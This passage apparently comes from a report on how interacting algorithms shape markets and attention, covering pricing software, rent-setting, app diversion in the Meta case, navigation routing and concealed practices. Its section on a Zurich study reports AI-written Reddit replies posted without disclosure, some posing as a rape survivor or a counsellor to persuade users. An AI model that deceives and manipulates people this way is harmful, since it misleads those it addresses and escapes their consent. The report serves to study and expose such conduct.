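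The evidence therefore points to coordination, with no sign of instability. In the 2021 version, where there were two stations and both had adopted pricing software, prices rose by an average of 4 cents a litre, or 2 euros for a 50-litre tank. It is less clear whether the coordination was between independent programs. The researchers could not see which software each station used, and Harrington (2024), an economist, notes that many German stations adopted the product of one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov call for a census of pricing software to find out whether margins rise because neighbouring stations use the same program or because they use different ones.

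### Raising the price and waiting for rivals to follow

Online sellers can use repricing tools that monitor rivals' offers and change prices by simple rules. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff finds that firms that started using a tool cut their own prices by 17 per cent on average, and market prices fell by almost 10 per cent. The usual rule was to undercut the cheapest rival, which works well against a seller who rarely changes prices but leads to a price war when a rival uses the same rule.

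The companies that make these tools responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price to try to get rivals to follow. Suppose two sellers offer the same lamp, which costs each of them $10. If both always charge 10 cents less than the other, the price soon falls to about $10. But if one seller's program raises its price back to $20 whenever the price reaches $14, the other program moves up to $19.90. They then undercut each other down to $14 and start again, so the price averages about $17.

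The second seller could stay at 14 dollars and make every sale, but it would earn only 4 dollars on each lamp. At 19.90 dollars it is still cheaper and earns 9.90 on each. Its undercutting rule also helps keep the price high, as the cheaper seller's rule did with the fly book.

Musolff found that when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. If that rise followed the average fall of almost 10 per cent, the market price would return to within 1 per cent of its original level, and shoppers would lose the saving that repricing tools had brought them. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different sets of products.

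These markets show both instability and coordination, because the price never settles but its cycle keeps it above the level of a price war. People designed the strategy to draw rivals' prices up, so the programs don't have to discover it as Q-learners do. US regulators accuse Amazon of pursuing a similar aim with a program called Project Nessie. In Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price, and cycling could become much more common if the available tools stay the same. Cycling is still fairly rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

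### Fast and slow sellers

Prices can also rise without resets or punishments if some sellers change their prices faster than others. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected prices from the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines. Two could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily, and two only once a week. The fast retailers reacted quickly when slower ones changed their prices. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10 per cent more than the fastest, and the weekly ones about 30 per cent more.

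An invented example shows how speed can matter. Suppose each of two shops sells this many packets a day:

packets = 12 − 2 × own markup + rival's markup

If both shops set their prices at the same time, each does best with a markup (price minus cost) of $4. Now suppose one shop sets its price on Sunday, and the other responds within the hour with whatever price is best for it.

| Pricing | Slow shop's markup | Fast shop's markup | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
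|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 4.00 | 4.00 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| One after the other | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |

The slow shop gains little from a price cut, because the fast shop will lower its own price before many customers have switched. If the slow shop raises its price, the fast shop will raise its own a little too. The slow shop therefore chooses a higher price than it otherwise would, and both shops earn more. Neither threatens the other, and the fast shop does what is best for itself at every moment.

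Brown and MacKay fitted a fuller version of this model to their five retailers. It predicts prices 5 per cent higher and profits 10 per cent higher than if all five set prices at the same time, while consumers lose 4 per cent of their benefit from these purchases. These are simulation results, and the observed price gaps may have other causes, such as customers who trust one retailer more. But if the model is right, shoppers pay more without any instability or tacit coordination, because each retailer is only responding to its rivals' prices.

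This makes the problem hard to detect. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown point out that an investigator looking for stable, equal prices, which are typical of collusion in standard models, would miss a market where the seller with the better algorithm charges less than its rivals. The investigator would need to know how each firm's pricing technology works.

### One supplier for many landlords

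Firms can also raise prices together by using the same supplier, and US renters accused their landlords of doing this. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed a series of lawsuits against RealPage, a Texas software company, and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The federal government sued RealPage in 2024.

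According to the Justice Department, landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their rents, which its software used to set prices for their competitors. Some features of the software limited rent cuts or kept competitors' rents in line. RealPage also held meetings at which competing property managers shared sensitive information.

If this is true, the case differs from one involving independent programs. Programs that belong to separate landlords can respond only to what they can observe, such as advertised rents. A shared supplier can also know what tenants actually pay, and it can design its software to raise its customers' rents together. Lawyers call this *hub-and-spoke* collusion, with the supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes. It is closer to one optimizer with many customers than to many optimizers learning together.

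RealPage has publicly defended itself by saying that landlords are free to reject its recommendations and that its software recommends lower rents as well as higher ones. The landlords that settled with renters also deny wrongdoing. The freedom to reject recommendations doesn't rule out coordination, because rents would still rise together if enough landlords usually accepted them. But a program that predicts demand better might raise rents for any landlord who used it, so higher rents alone don't prove coordination.

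Harrington (2024) proposes a test to distinguish between these explanations. If firms decide independently to adopt a supplier's program, adopters' average price should not depend on how many firms adopt it. If firms coordinate their decisions, that price should rise with the number of adopters. A court could apply the test to rents by comparing adopters' average rents in neighbourhoods where few landlords use a program and in neighbourhoods where many do.

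Margins at German petrol stations rose only when all the stations in a small market had adopted pricing software. Under Harrington's test this looks like coordinated adoption, but the same pattern would probably appear if the stations bought software independently and their programs then learned not to undercut each other. The test therefore works best alongside evidence of how the firms came to adopt the program and what the supplier designed it to do.

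### What the rent settlements changed

No court has ruled on whether RealPage and its customers broke the law. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with the company, with these main terms:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Calculating a rent | The software may not use competitors' confidential data |
| Training the models | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old |
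| Location | Models may not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state |
| Design | RealPage must remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align competitors' rents |
| Surveys and meetings | RealPage may not survey the market for sensitive information or discuss pricing strategies at its meetings about the software |

RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government in its case against landlords. It did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, Newsday reported.

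The renters' own settlements with dozens of landlords and property managers create a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official website for the settlements. The court approved the settlements in October 2026. The size of the fund does not measure how much rents rose, because both sides agreed on it to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The case therefore includes serious allegations of coordination, but no finding that it took place and no established cost to renters.

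State governments have continued their own cases. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports a ruling that the attorneys general of four states and Washington, D.C., can seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. They can't seek damages for their residents, because the private settlements already cover those claims.

Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust advocacy group, called the federal settlement a "sham" because it leaves RealPage free to use public data, according to Common Dreams. The German study lends this objection some support, because petrol stations' prices were public and margins still rose when every station in a small market adopted pricing software. Rents may be harder to coordinate this way, because apartments differ more than petrol does and a lease usually fixes the rent for months.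 But a ban on sharing confidential data does not stop programs from learning to coordinate using public prices.

Two state laws from October 2025 go further than the settlement, and neither is limited to confidential data. New York's, in force since December 2025, bars landlords from setting rents with software that collects rents or lease terms from several owners and uses them to recommend a price. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing algorithm, in any industry, that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. Firms may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce others into adopting its prices. The law also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

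California's definition leaves out a program that only one firm uses, even if it has learned to punish every price cut. Clark and Ershov note that most countries' competition laws also don't forbid a firm from adopting pricing software on its own. They suggest that regulators test programs in simulated markets and flag any that respond to a rival's price cut in a way that keeps prices high. Such a test might catch a program like Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners. The programs used by the fast allergy-medicine retailers would probably pass, because it is normal competition for a seller to follow a rival's price cut only as far as its own immediate profit requires. Their effect on prices comes from the difference in speed between sellers, which a test of one program at a time does not measure.

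## Field evidence from apps that share users: social media and navigation

Social media apps are free, so researchers can't follow prices from one company's system to another's as they can with petrol. The apps compete for time instead, and when users move an hour from Facebook to YouTube, this couples the two feeds. To measure this, researchers make one app costly or unavailable and record where the time goes. Economists call the share of the lost time that moves to another app the *diversion* to that app.

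Many of these measurements became public through a trial. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta, arguing that the company had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC counted only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe as competitors. Meta answered that TikTok and YouTube compete for the same people's time. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025). His opinion, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), describes a paid experiment, three outages and a national ban.

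Boasberg had to decide whether rivals would take enough of users' time from Meta to stop it from making its apps noticeably worse. Coupling requires only that a measurable amount of time moves between apps, so the experiments are more direct evidence of coupling than of the legal conclusion.

### Paying people to use Facebook less

John List, an economist who testified for Meta, recruited about 6,000 people and tracked how long they spent on each app on their phones. He then offered a random half of them $4 for every hour they cut from their use of either Facebook or Instagram, and gave the others a fixed weekly payment. Over the next four weeks, the people with the incentive used the app in question about two-thirds less.

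List is one of nine economists who give the detailed results in a later paper. All nine worked for Meta in the case, though Meta did not fund the paper. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, estimate where the time went and how much each destination grew as a result:

| Destination | Share of time leaving Facebook | Growth of destination | Share of time leaving Instagram | Growth of destination |
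|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the phone | 39% | 2% | 29% | 1% |
| Games | 14% | 11% | 3% | 2% |
| Web browser | 10% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| YouTube | 8% | 21% | 19% | 16% |
| TikTok | 5% | 27% | 10% | 18% |
| Meta's other app | 5% | 40% | 13% | 16% |
| Snapchat | 1% | 19% | 2% | 14% |

When people were paid to use Facebook less, they spent about 24 minutes of each hour they gave up off their phones, 9 on games, 5 on YouTube and only 3 on TikTok. But they had spent much less time on TikTok to begin with, so this small gain raised their TikTok use by 27 per cent. TikTok's software would have received about a quarter more viewing data from them, and nothing in that data would have shown that the payment caused the increase.

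"Off the phone" means all time not counted as phone use, so it includes television and laptops as well as sleep and dinner. The Instagram figure is also imprecise, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly 60 per cent.

Boasberg gave most weight to the ratio between an app's share of the time people took from Facebook and the share of their time it already had. A ratio of 1 means the app gained only its usual share and was no special substitute for Facebook. Among people who cut their Facebook use, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. No other app was much above 1. Games gained a lot of time mainly because people already played them a lot.

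The FTC objected that people abandon a product more readily if a monopolist has already made it worse, so high diversion could be a result of monopoly. Economists call overlooking this the Cellophane fallacy. Boasberg replied that a decline in quality would not change which apps people turn to first. Whether or not there is a monopoly, the feeds are coupled because people move their time between them.

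### Time that leaves the phone

In *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2022) blocked apps completely instead of paying people to use them less. In spring 2021, 374 people, most of them recruited from university labs' volunteer lists, installed parental control software on their Android phones. Aridor used it to block Instagram for 124 of them and YouTube for 127, for one or two weeks, and compared both groups with the rest.

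Without Instagram, people spent about 23 per cent more time on other social apps. Without YouTube, they spent 15 per cent more time on social apps but no more on other entertainment apps. App-store categories therefore don't reliably show which systems share people's time.

Aridor's main estimates are that 82 per cent of the Instagram time and 93 per cent of the YouTube time was no longer spent on the phone at all. Software on participants' computers recorded only 1.6 more minutes of Instagram a day and about 9 more of YouTube. YouTube users had spent 49 minutes a day on the phone app, so their increase on computers isn't negligible, but it leaves most of the missing time unexplained.

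These shares are far higher than those in the payment experiment, though the two results may be consistent. Aridor's margin of error for Instagram runs from 26 to 94 per cent, which includes Goodman and colleagues' 29 per cent. His participants were also younger. According to Kellogg Insight's *If Your Favorite App Disappeared, How Would You Spend That Time?* (2023), a summary of an earlier version of the study, their average age was 26 and habit influenced where they went next. In Aridor's model, people without such habits would have spent about 30 per cent less of their time on the leading social and entertainment apps.

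Both experiments suggest that the total time people spend on feeds isn't fixed. A feed that becomes more absorbing can take hours from sleep or conversation as well as from other feeds. A rival feed's own usage data would then show only part of the change.

Participants' friends and favourite video makers stayed on the blocked app, which gave participants a reason to wait for it to come back. An outage or a ban, by contrast, removes the app for everyone at once.

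### Three outages and a ban

The District Court considered four such events:

| Event | Change on other apps |
|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018 (90 minutes) | Time on Facebook rose 7% |
| Meta outage, October 2021 (several hours) | TikTok gained the most time, then YouTube |
| TikTok shutdown in the US, January 2025 (about half a day) | Instagram use rose 58% or 72%, Facebook use 10% or 12%, depending on the measurement |
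| TikTok ban in India, from 2020 (after nine months) | Time on Facebook rose over 60%, time on Instagram 150% |

When Meta's apps went down in 2021, its short-video feature, Reels, was still new. Many people had presumably opened Facebook or Instagram to see posts from friends, yet they turned to TikTok more than to any other app. Two apps can therefore be coupled before they offer similar features.

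The most recent evidence comes from the US shutdown, during which teenagers doubled their time on Instagram. Some of that increase may have come from people looking for news of the shutdown. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Boasberg writes that Facebook received a larger share of the freed time than Instagram did, but given these percentages, that would be possible only if Americans normally spent about five times as long on Facebook as on Instagram.

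India's TikTok ban lasted long enough to show more than how users improvise for a day. But Facebook and Instagram might have grown in India even without the ban, and that outcome can't be observed. List therefore built a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of other countries, with weights chosen to match India before the ban.

Suppose an index of Indian use ran 100, 104, 108 in the three months before a ban. It ran 100, 102, 104 in country A and 100, 106, 112 in country B. Neither country alone matches India, but their average does. If A then reaches 106 and B reaches 118, their average of 112 is the estimate for India without the ban. If India actually reaches 150, the estimated effect of the ban is 38 points.

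In List's comparison, time on Facebook in the synthetic India did not change over the nine months, so the whole rise of more than 60 per cent in the real one counts as the ban's effect. Time on Instagram rose by about 25 per cent in the synthetic India and 150 per cent in the real one, so the ban roughly doubled time on Instagram.

A synthetic control works only if nothing else sets the country apart after the event. Instagram introduced Reels in 2020, and a replacement for TikTok would have been worth more in a country that had just lost TikTok. The nine-month figures therefore reflect both people's search for a substitute and Meta's efforts to provide one. They are a good measure of how much a whole group of apps adjusts when one disappears, but not of how similar people thought the apps were beforehand.

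### From friends' posts to recommended video

TikTok reached the United States in 2018. Its software selects a feed of short videos, mostly from strangers, according to each viewer's interests. In 2021 Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing the time active users spent on Facebook by 4 to 7 per cent, and by 17 to 26 per cent among those who had installed TikTok.

Meta's response was expensive, as the District Court describes. Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. It spent about 4 billion dollars on Reels in 2024 and expected to spend about 4.5 billion in 2025. Reels also carried fewer advertisements than the rest of the apps, and TikTok estimated that the shift to Reels would cost Meta 6 per cent of its advertising revenue in 2022.

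By January 2025, Americans spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time on content from friends. The share of Instagram time spent on Reels, its short videos, had more than tripled in two years. YouTube had added its own short videos, called Shorts. TikTok had moved the other way, adding private messages and a tab for friends' videos, though people spend only about 1 per cent of their TikTok time in that tab. The company told Australian regulators that TikTok videos, Reels and Shorts were almost indistinguishable by design.

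A ranking program can respond to what a person watched minutes ago, whereas managers take months to notice that users are spending less time in their app and to build a new feature. The trial evidence is mostly about managers. It includes budgets, board papers and testimony that Instagram's head had to open monthly leadership dinners with a report on TikTok's growth. This is strong evidence that one company's feed changed what another company built, but it shows little about how the ranking programs affect each other day to day.

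Boasberg lists several causes besides rivalry, including the spread of smartphones, faster mobile data, better AI, stale friend lists and a growing reluctance to post in public. Instagram's own analysts wrote that the app was running out of friends' posts to show. A company with no rivals might also have moved towards recommended video, though perhaps more slowly.

Each company had its own reason to copy whatever was taking its users' time, so their apps could converge without the companies coordinating. Video makers often post the same clip on all four apps. Someone who leaves TikTok for Reels may therefore see many of the same videos, while a different company's system learns from that person's reactions.

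### Better apps, or apps that hold people longer?

Boasberg found that Meta's apps had kept improving. His best evidence is an experiment in which Meta withheld Reels from a random group of Instagram users. Those who had Reels spent almost 50 per cent more time on Instagram, opened it over 10 per cent more often and were about 5 per cent less likely to stop using it. In another test, Facebook showed some people 20 per cent more content from friends and others 20 per cent less, and the time they spent on Facebook hardly changed. He concluded that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted.

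The FTC relied on surveys in which users said they wanted more posts from friends, and in which their ratings of Facebook and Instagram had fallen over the years. Boasberg replied that the ratings mostly followed the news. They rose when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised much of his wealth to charity, and they differed widely between countries where the apps were identical. That is a good reason not to use the ratings as a measure of quality, but it doesn't justify dismissing the request for friends' posts, which concerned the product itself. Boasberg answered that request with evidence of how people used the apps.

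The alternative view is that the apps converged on whatever holds people's attention. Longer use is consistent with either view, and in Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms, people can spend more time on a service while benefiting less from it. Goodman and colleagues use the payment experiment to estimate that Facebook is worth about $3.40 a day to the average user and Instagram about $2.10. These estimates don't settle the matter either, because they assume that people's choices reveal how much they benefit. People may also want payment to give up something that harms them, as a smoker would with cigarettes.

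The experiment with Reels could help separate the two views, because it already has comparable groups with and without the feature. The results in Boasberg's opinion cover time, visits and departures. Researchers could also ask both groups how satisfied they were the next morning, record their sleep, and offer everyone a lasting choice between Instagram with Reels and Instagram without it. If Reels is an improvement, people without it should be less satisfied, and most people should choose to have it. If it mainly captures time, people without it should be at least as satisfied and sleep longer, and many should choose to stay without it.

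Even those data could mislead if people had acquired a taste for short videos on TikTok, because they would then welcome Reels partly as a result of using another company's feed. Researchers could check whether Reels had a smaller effect on people who had never used TikTok. The comparison would be imperfect because people who already liked short videos were more likely to install TikTok.

Boasberg left open the possibility that the apps have improved but are still worse than they would be if Meta faced more competition.

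### Two roads and one traffic report

Navigation apps compete for drivers, but they also affect each other because their drivers share the roads. When one app sends cars down a street, those cars slow the ones that another app has sent there.

Suppose 1,000 cars leave a suburb every 15 minutes and can take either of two roads. Each road takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 50 cars on it, so an even split gives everyone a 20-minute trip. Suppose also that navigation apps always recommend the road that was faster in the previous 15 minutes. Once one road is slightly slower, all the drivers with an app switch back and forth between the two, much like the drivers in Farina and Perdomo's traffic example.

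If drivers without an app continue to split evenly, the journey times are as follows:

| Drivers who follow an app | Less crowded road | More crowded road | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| 30% | 17 min | 23 min | 20.9 min |
| 60% | 14 min | 26 min | 23.6 min |
| All | 10 min | 30 min | 30 min |

The average is 20 + 10r² minutes, where r is the share of drivers who follow an app. The first users therefore add little to the average, and each additional group of the same size adds more. Ten apps with a tenth of the drivers each produce the same swings as one app with all of them, if they read the same traffic and update at the same moment. A single large company could stop the swings by dividing its drivers between the roads, but one of ten small companies could divide only its own drivers.

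Real drivers react less abruptly. In *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti model drivers who gradually imitate the route preferences of earlier drivers, while traffic takes time to build up and clear. Imitation lets the network carry as much traffic as it can, but traffic may never settle if delays don't rise steeply enough as roads fill, or if drivers imitate each other at an unsuitable rate. The paper illustrates these findings with simulations and data from highway sensors. Such sensors count cars but don't record which drivers are following an app, so their data can show swings between roads but not whether apps caused them.

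### Real route suggestions in three Italian cities

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) tested real services' route recommendations with simulated cars. They used location records from vehicles in Florence, Milan and Rome to estimate the trips people make during the morning peak, and requested routes for those trips from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom.

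The services' routes for the same trips overlapped by 76 per cent on average, and by 68 to 97 per cent depending on the services. The companies had each built their own system, but they mostly found the same fast roads.

In the simulation, some cars followed a service's advice and the rest took a randomly altered version of the fastest route, to represent drivers with imperfect knowledge. Cornacchia and colleagues raised the share that followed the advice from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They measured *route diversity*, the number of road segments that at least one car used, and carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they found the following:

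| City | Fall in route diversity when everyone follows | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | Lowest when 70–80% follow, after which part of the benefit disappears |
| Milan | 4–7% | 19–22% lower with Google or TomTom when everyone follows; Bing and Mapbox do best at 60–70% |
| Rome | 10–14% | Lowest when 20–70% follow, depending on the service; four of the six services eventually raise emissions, by up to 9% |

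When few drivers used the services, route diversity rose very slightly because the advice sent some cars down roads that other drivers had overlooked. In light traffic, the services mostly reduced emissions regardless of how many drivers used them. The version of TomTom that tries to save fuel followed the same pattern as the others, since a route that saves fuel for one car may not do so once thousands of cars take it.

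Cornacchia and colleagues then built an artificial city with a grid of identical streets to find out why the benefit fades. When all the cars travelled between the same two points, emissions kept falling as more cars took the fastest route, even though route diversity fell too. When a second stream of cars crossed the first, emissions stopped falling. Using fewer roads therefore becomes harmful when the popular routes meet at the same junctions.

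The results were similar when drivers in the same city used different services, which is the case that matters most for a shared population. With Kohli's simulated investors, adding more AI providers likewise did little because their risk rules stayed the same. The simulated navigation services do not respond to each other, but they crowd the same roads because each is solving nearly the same problem.

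Apps can also affect people who never use them. Highways and main roads make up about 6 per cent of the three cities' networks. In Florence, their share of emissions rose from 18 per cent when nobody followed the advice to 36 per cent when everyone did. Some people who live beside those roads would breathe worse air, while the air on quieter streets would get cleaner.

These figures depend on how much routes vary among drivers without an app. The main simulation picks those drivers' routes after multiplying each road's expected travel time by a random number between 1 and 5, which creates a lot of variety for the apps to remove. Cornacchia and colleagues report consistent results with upper limits of 3 and 7, so the direction of the effect seems sound even if its size is uncertain.

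A more serious limitation is that the services gave routes for typical traffic on a future date. They could not react to jams caused by their own advice, so the simulation could not produce the swings between two roads. Cornacchia and colleagues expect that adding this feedback would make the concentration worse, but it could also reduce it if live traffic data led the apps to steer drivers away from a road as it filled up. The paper cites a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which Google's routes reduced travel time by 6.5 per cent and emissions by 1.7 per cent. Both studies could be right, because the effect depends on the city, the traffic and how many drivers follow the advice.

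### The effect of several feeds on wellbeing

These studies measure how people divide their time among apps and which routes cars take, but none measures how several feeds together affect people's beliefs or wellbeing. Goodman and colleagues mention earlier experiments that paid people to use apps such as Facebook or Instagram less, or not at all, before researchers measured their wellbeing or political attitudes. Such results are harder to interpret when people divert their time to other apps. Someone who gives up Instagram may spend a fifth of that time on YouTube and a tenth on TikTok, so the experiment partly compares one mixture of feeds with another.

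A better experiment would randomly assign people to give up one company's feed, another company's, all of them or none. People who gave up a single feed might move to the others and see little improvement in sleep or mood, while people who gave up all of them improved a lot. In that case, studies that removed one feed at a time would find almost no harm, even though the feeds together caused substantial harm.

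## What operators concealed: evidence from court files and disclosed experiments

Usage records show that people move their time from one app to another, but they seldom show what each company was trying to achieve or what it concealed. Most evidence about that comes from lawsuits, which force companies to hand over internal documents, and from operators that admit what they did.

An operator that hides its methods from rivals keeps an advantage over their systems. Sarao's spoofing, for example, worked only while other traders' programs treated his sell orders as genuine. Hiding methods from the people a system steers makes those people less likely to resist or leave, and hiding them from regulators keeps regulators from stopping the practice. An operator can hide its methods from one group but not another, as when a shop's rivals understand its pricing program but its customers have never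 heard of it.

Often the operators aren't hiding anything. A video app's engineers may not know that a user has just spent an hour with a persuasive chatbot, because neither company has a reason to tell the other. Users then have no one to sue, though they can be as exposed as if the companies had kept the information secret.

### Project Nessie

In September 2023 the FTC and a group of states sued Amazon for illegally maintaining monopolies. One of their claims concerns Project Nessie, a pricing algorithm. Judge John Chun of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington set out the allegations in his *Sealed Order on Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs’ Motion to Bifurcate* (2024).

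According to the complaint, Amazon's usual pricing software matched any price change by a monitored store to the penny and never cut a price first. A store that cut its price therefore had little to gain. Nessie, by contrast, raised prices first. Insurance Journal's *New FTC Court Filing* (2023) reports that Amazon began testing in 2010 whether other online stores tracked its prices, and found that many matched its increases. From 2014, Nessie estimated how likely the store with the lowest price for a product was to follow an increase. Amazon raised prices where that was most likely, and kept the higher price if the other store followed.

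An invented example shows why it is valuable for Amazon to predict whether another store will follow its price increase. Amazon and the other store each sell 100 kettles a day at $30, and each kettle costs them $25. Amazon raises its price to $32. If the other store follows, each sells 95 a day and Amazon earns $665 a day instead of $500. If it doesn't, Amazon sells only 20 that day, earns $140 and returns its price to $30. If a successful increase lasts ten days, trying it raises Amazon's expected profit when the chance that the other store follows is above 18 per cent. If it lasts only one day, the chance must be above 69 per cent.

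The FTC alleges that Nessie brought Amazon more than $1 billion in excess profit between 2016 and 2018, according to Courthouse News. Amazon's own estimate in 2018 was $334 million a year, according to ABC 17 News' *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion*. Neither figure includes what customers paid at other stores that followed Amazon's price increases.

The FTC alleges that Amazon switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. Amazon allegedly paused it for Prime Day sales and the winter holidays, when the press and shoppers were paying more attention, and then ran it more widely to make up for the pause. The FTC also alleges that Amazon stopped using Nessie in 2019 only because of regulatory scrutiny, and that in January 2022 a senior executive asked about reviving it.

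The seasonal pauses are weaker evidence of concealment than they seem, because a seller with nothing to hide might pause too. Shoppers probably compare prices more on Prime Day, so a failed increase would lose more sales. Rivals could see every price, as the scheme required, and matching Amazon's increases was profitable for them even though they could not see its predictions. Shoppers had more reason to object, and the FTC alleges that Amazon chose products whose increases other stores would match partly because shoppers were then less likely to notice.

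Amazon's spokesman, Tim Doyle, gave a different account. He said that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that Amazon ran it on some products for a few years, then scrapped it because it didn't work as intended. Programs that react to each other can push prices down too far, and a program that tests whether a rival will follow an increase could stop this. The products' earlier margins would help decide between the two accounts. Amazon's explanation is plausible if most of the products were selling near or below cost before Nessie raised their prices, but not if they were already earning a normal profit.

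Amazon also argues that it may set its own prices, and that other stores' independent reactions don't make this illegal. Chun agreed that parallel pricing is lawful by itself, but he let the claim proceed in September 2024 because the allegations, if true, would show an anticompetitive purpose. In March 2025 he rejected New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's consumer-protection claims over Nessie. Legal Newsline quotes his reasoning that Amazon was charging prices that other stores would match, and Law360 reports that he found nothing deceptive about concealing the program.

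As of December 2026, no court has decided whether the FTC's account of Nessie is true. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that both sides filed their last answers to each other's pretrial requests on 25 November, and that replies are due on 23 December. Chun is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027, though Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether a related California trial should delay it, as Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports.

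### An auction with an invented bidder

The FTC and 22 states sued Amazon again in August 2026, this time over its auctions for advertisements in search results. The Star's *Amazon sued by FTC, 22 US states over ad sales practices* (2026) notes that marketers' computer systems bid in these auctions. The case therefore concerns what one operator hid from other companies' optimizers. Those companies are Amazon's customers, and some also compete with it to sell goods.

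According to the FTC, Amazon told advertisers that a winner paid one cent more than the next bid, but in 2019 it secretly added a surcharge. Suppose one shop bids $1.00 for a click and the next bids 60 cents. Under the advertised rule, the first shop pays 61 cents. If Amazon replaces the second bid with a substitute it calculates at 95 cents, the first shop pays 95 cents. Amazon allegedly called this substitute an "invented auction participant" in internal documents. The FTC alleges that by 2024 advertisers were paying their full bid about 80 per cent of the time, up from between 30 and 40 per cent in 2021. It also alleges that Amazon gave false answers to some advertisers who asked whether the auction had changed.

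In Paes Leme and colleagues' models, the payment rule can determine whether autobidders' bids settle or cycle, so bidding software designed for the advertised auction would have been prepared for the wrong one. But the software also receives a record of every payment. If it tried lower bids, those records could show that it still won and paid less.

Amazon (2026) similarly argues that advertisers adjust their bids to results, not to descriptions of the auction. It adds that nobody pays more than their bid, and that the average cost per click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024. But flat prices don't show what advertisers would have paid without a surcharge. The FTC also quotes an internal Amazon warning that disclosure would start a "downward spiral" of lower bids. If the quotation is fair, some Amazon staff believed that advertisers had not fully adjusted.

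### AI accounts in a debate forum

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models write replies and posted 1,783 of them from accounts that seemed to belong to people. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators afterwards, and the moderators told the members on 26 April 2025.

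The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three versions. One received only the post. Another also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had inferred from the person's earlier Reddit activity. The researchers had trained the third on past comments that won deltas.

| Replies | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
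| Human users, on average | 3% |
| AI with the post only | 17% |
| AI with personal details | 18% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |

The personal details, which caused much of the later anger, added only about one percentage point. The comparison with people is loose, because the human average includes hasty one-line replies and the analysis left out deleted posts. People also award deltas publicly, and nobody checked whether the changed opinions lasted.

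Some of the AI accounts claimed experiences that made their arguments hard to challenge. One posed as a male rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The moderators called the study psychological manipulation, complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university's ethics commission had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. It also told the moderators that the risks had been minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers defended the study's value to society and said they had checked every comment by hand, but they later decided not to publish. Reddit's chief legal officer,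 Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong and threatened legal action.

For four months, people argued with persuasion systems that neither they nor the moderators knew existed. Lee wrote that Reddit had detected many of the fake accounts, but the company did not know about the experiment behind them. Reddit's ranking software uses votes, so votes for the AI replies could affect which comments other members saw first. The researchers themselves couldn't tell how many of the "human" comments in their comparison came from somebody else's bots.

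These systems were borderline optimizers. They apparently did not learn from the deltas they won during the experiment, although past deltas had shaped one of them. A company that retrained its model on each week's successes would have been running a full optimizer in the same forum, and members would not have seen any difference.

### More advertisements for people who will stay

A company can also treat people differently without explaining it to them, even when it doesn't hide the practice from a court. In the FTC's case against Meta, Judge Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia accepted as mostly true that Meta shows more ads to users it predicts will cut their use least in response.

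Suppose Meta raises the number of advertisements from 10 to 11 an hour. Someone who stays for the full hour sees 11, but someone who reacts by leaving after 48 minutes sees about nine, fewer than the 10 they would have seen before. Meta gains from the extra advertisement only with the first person.

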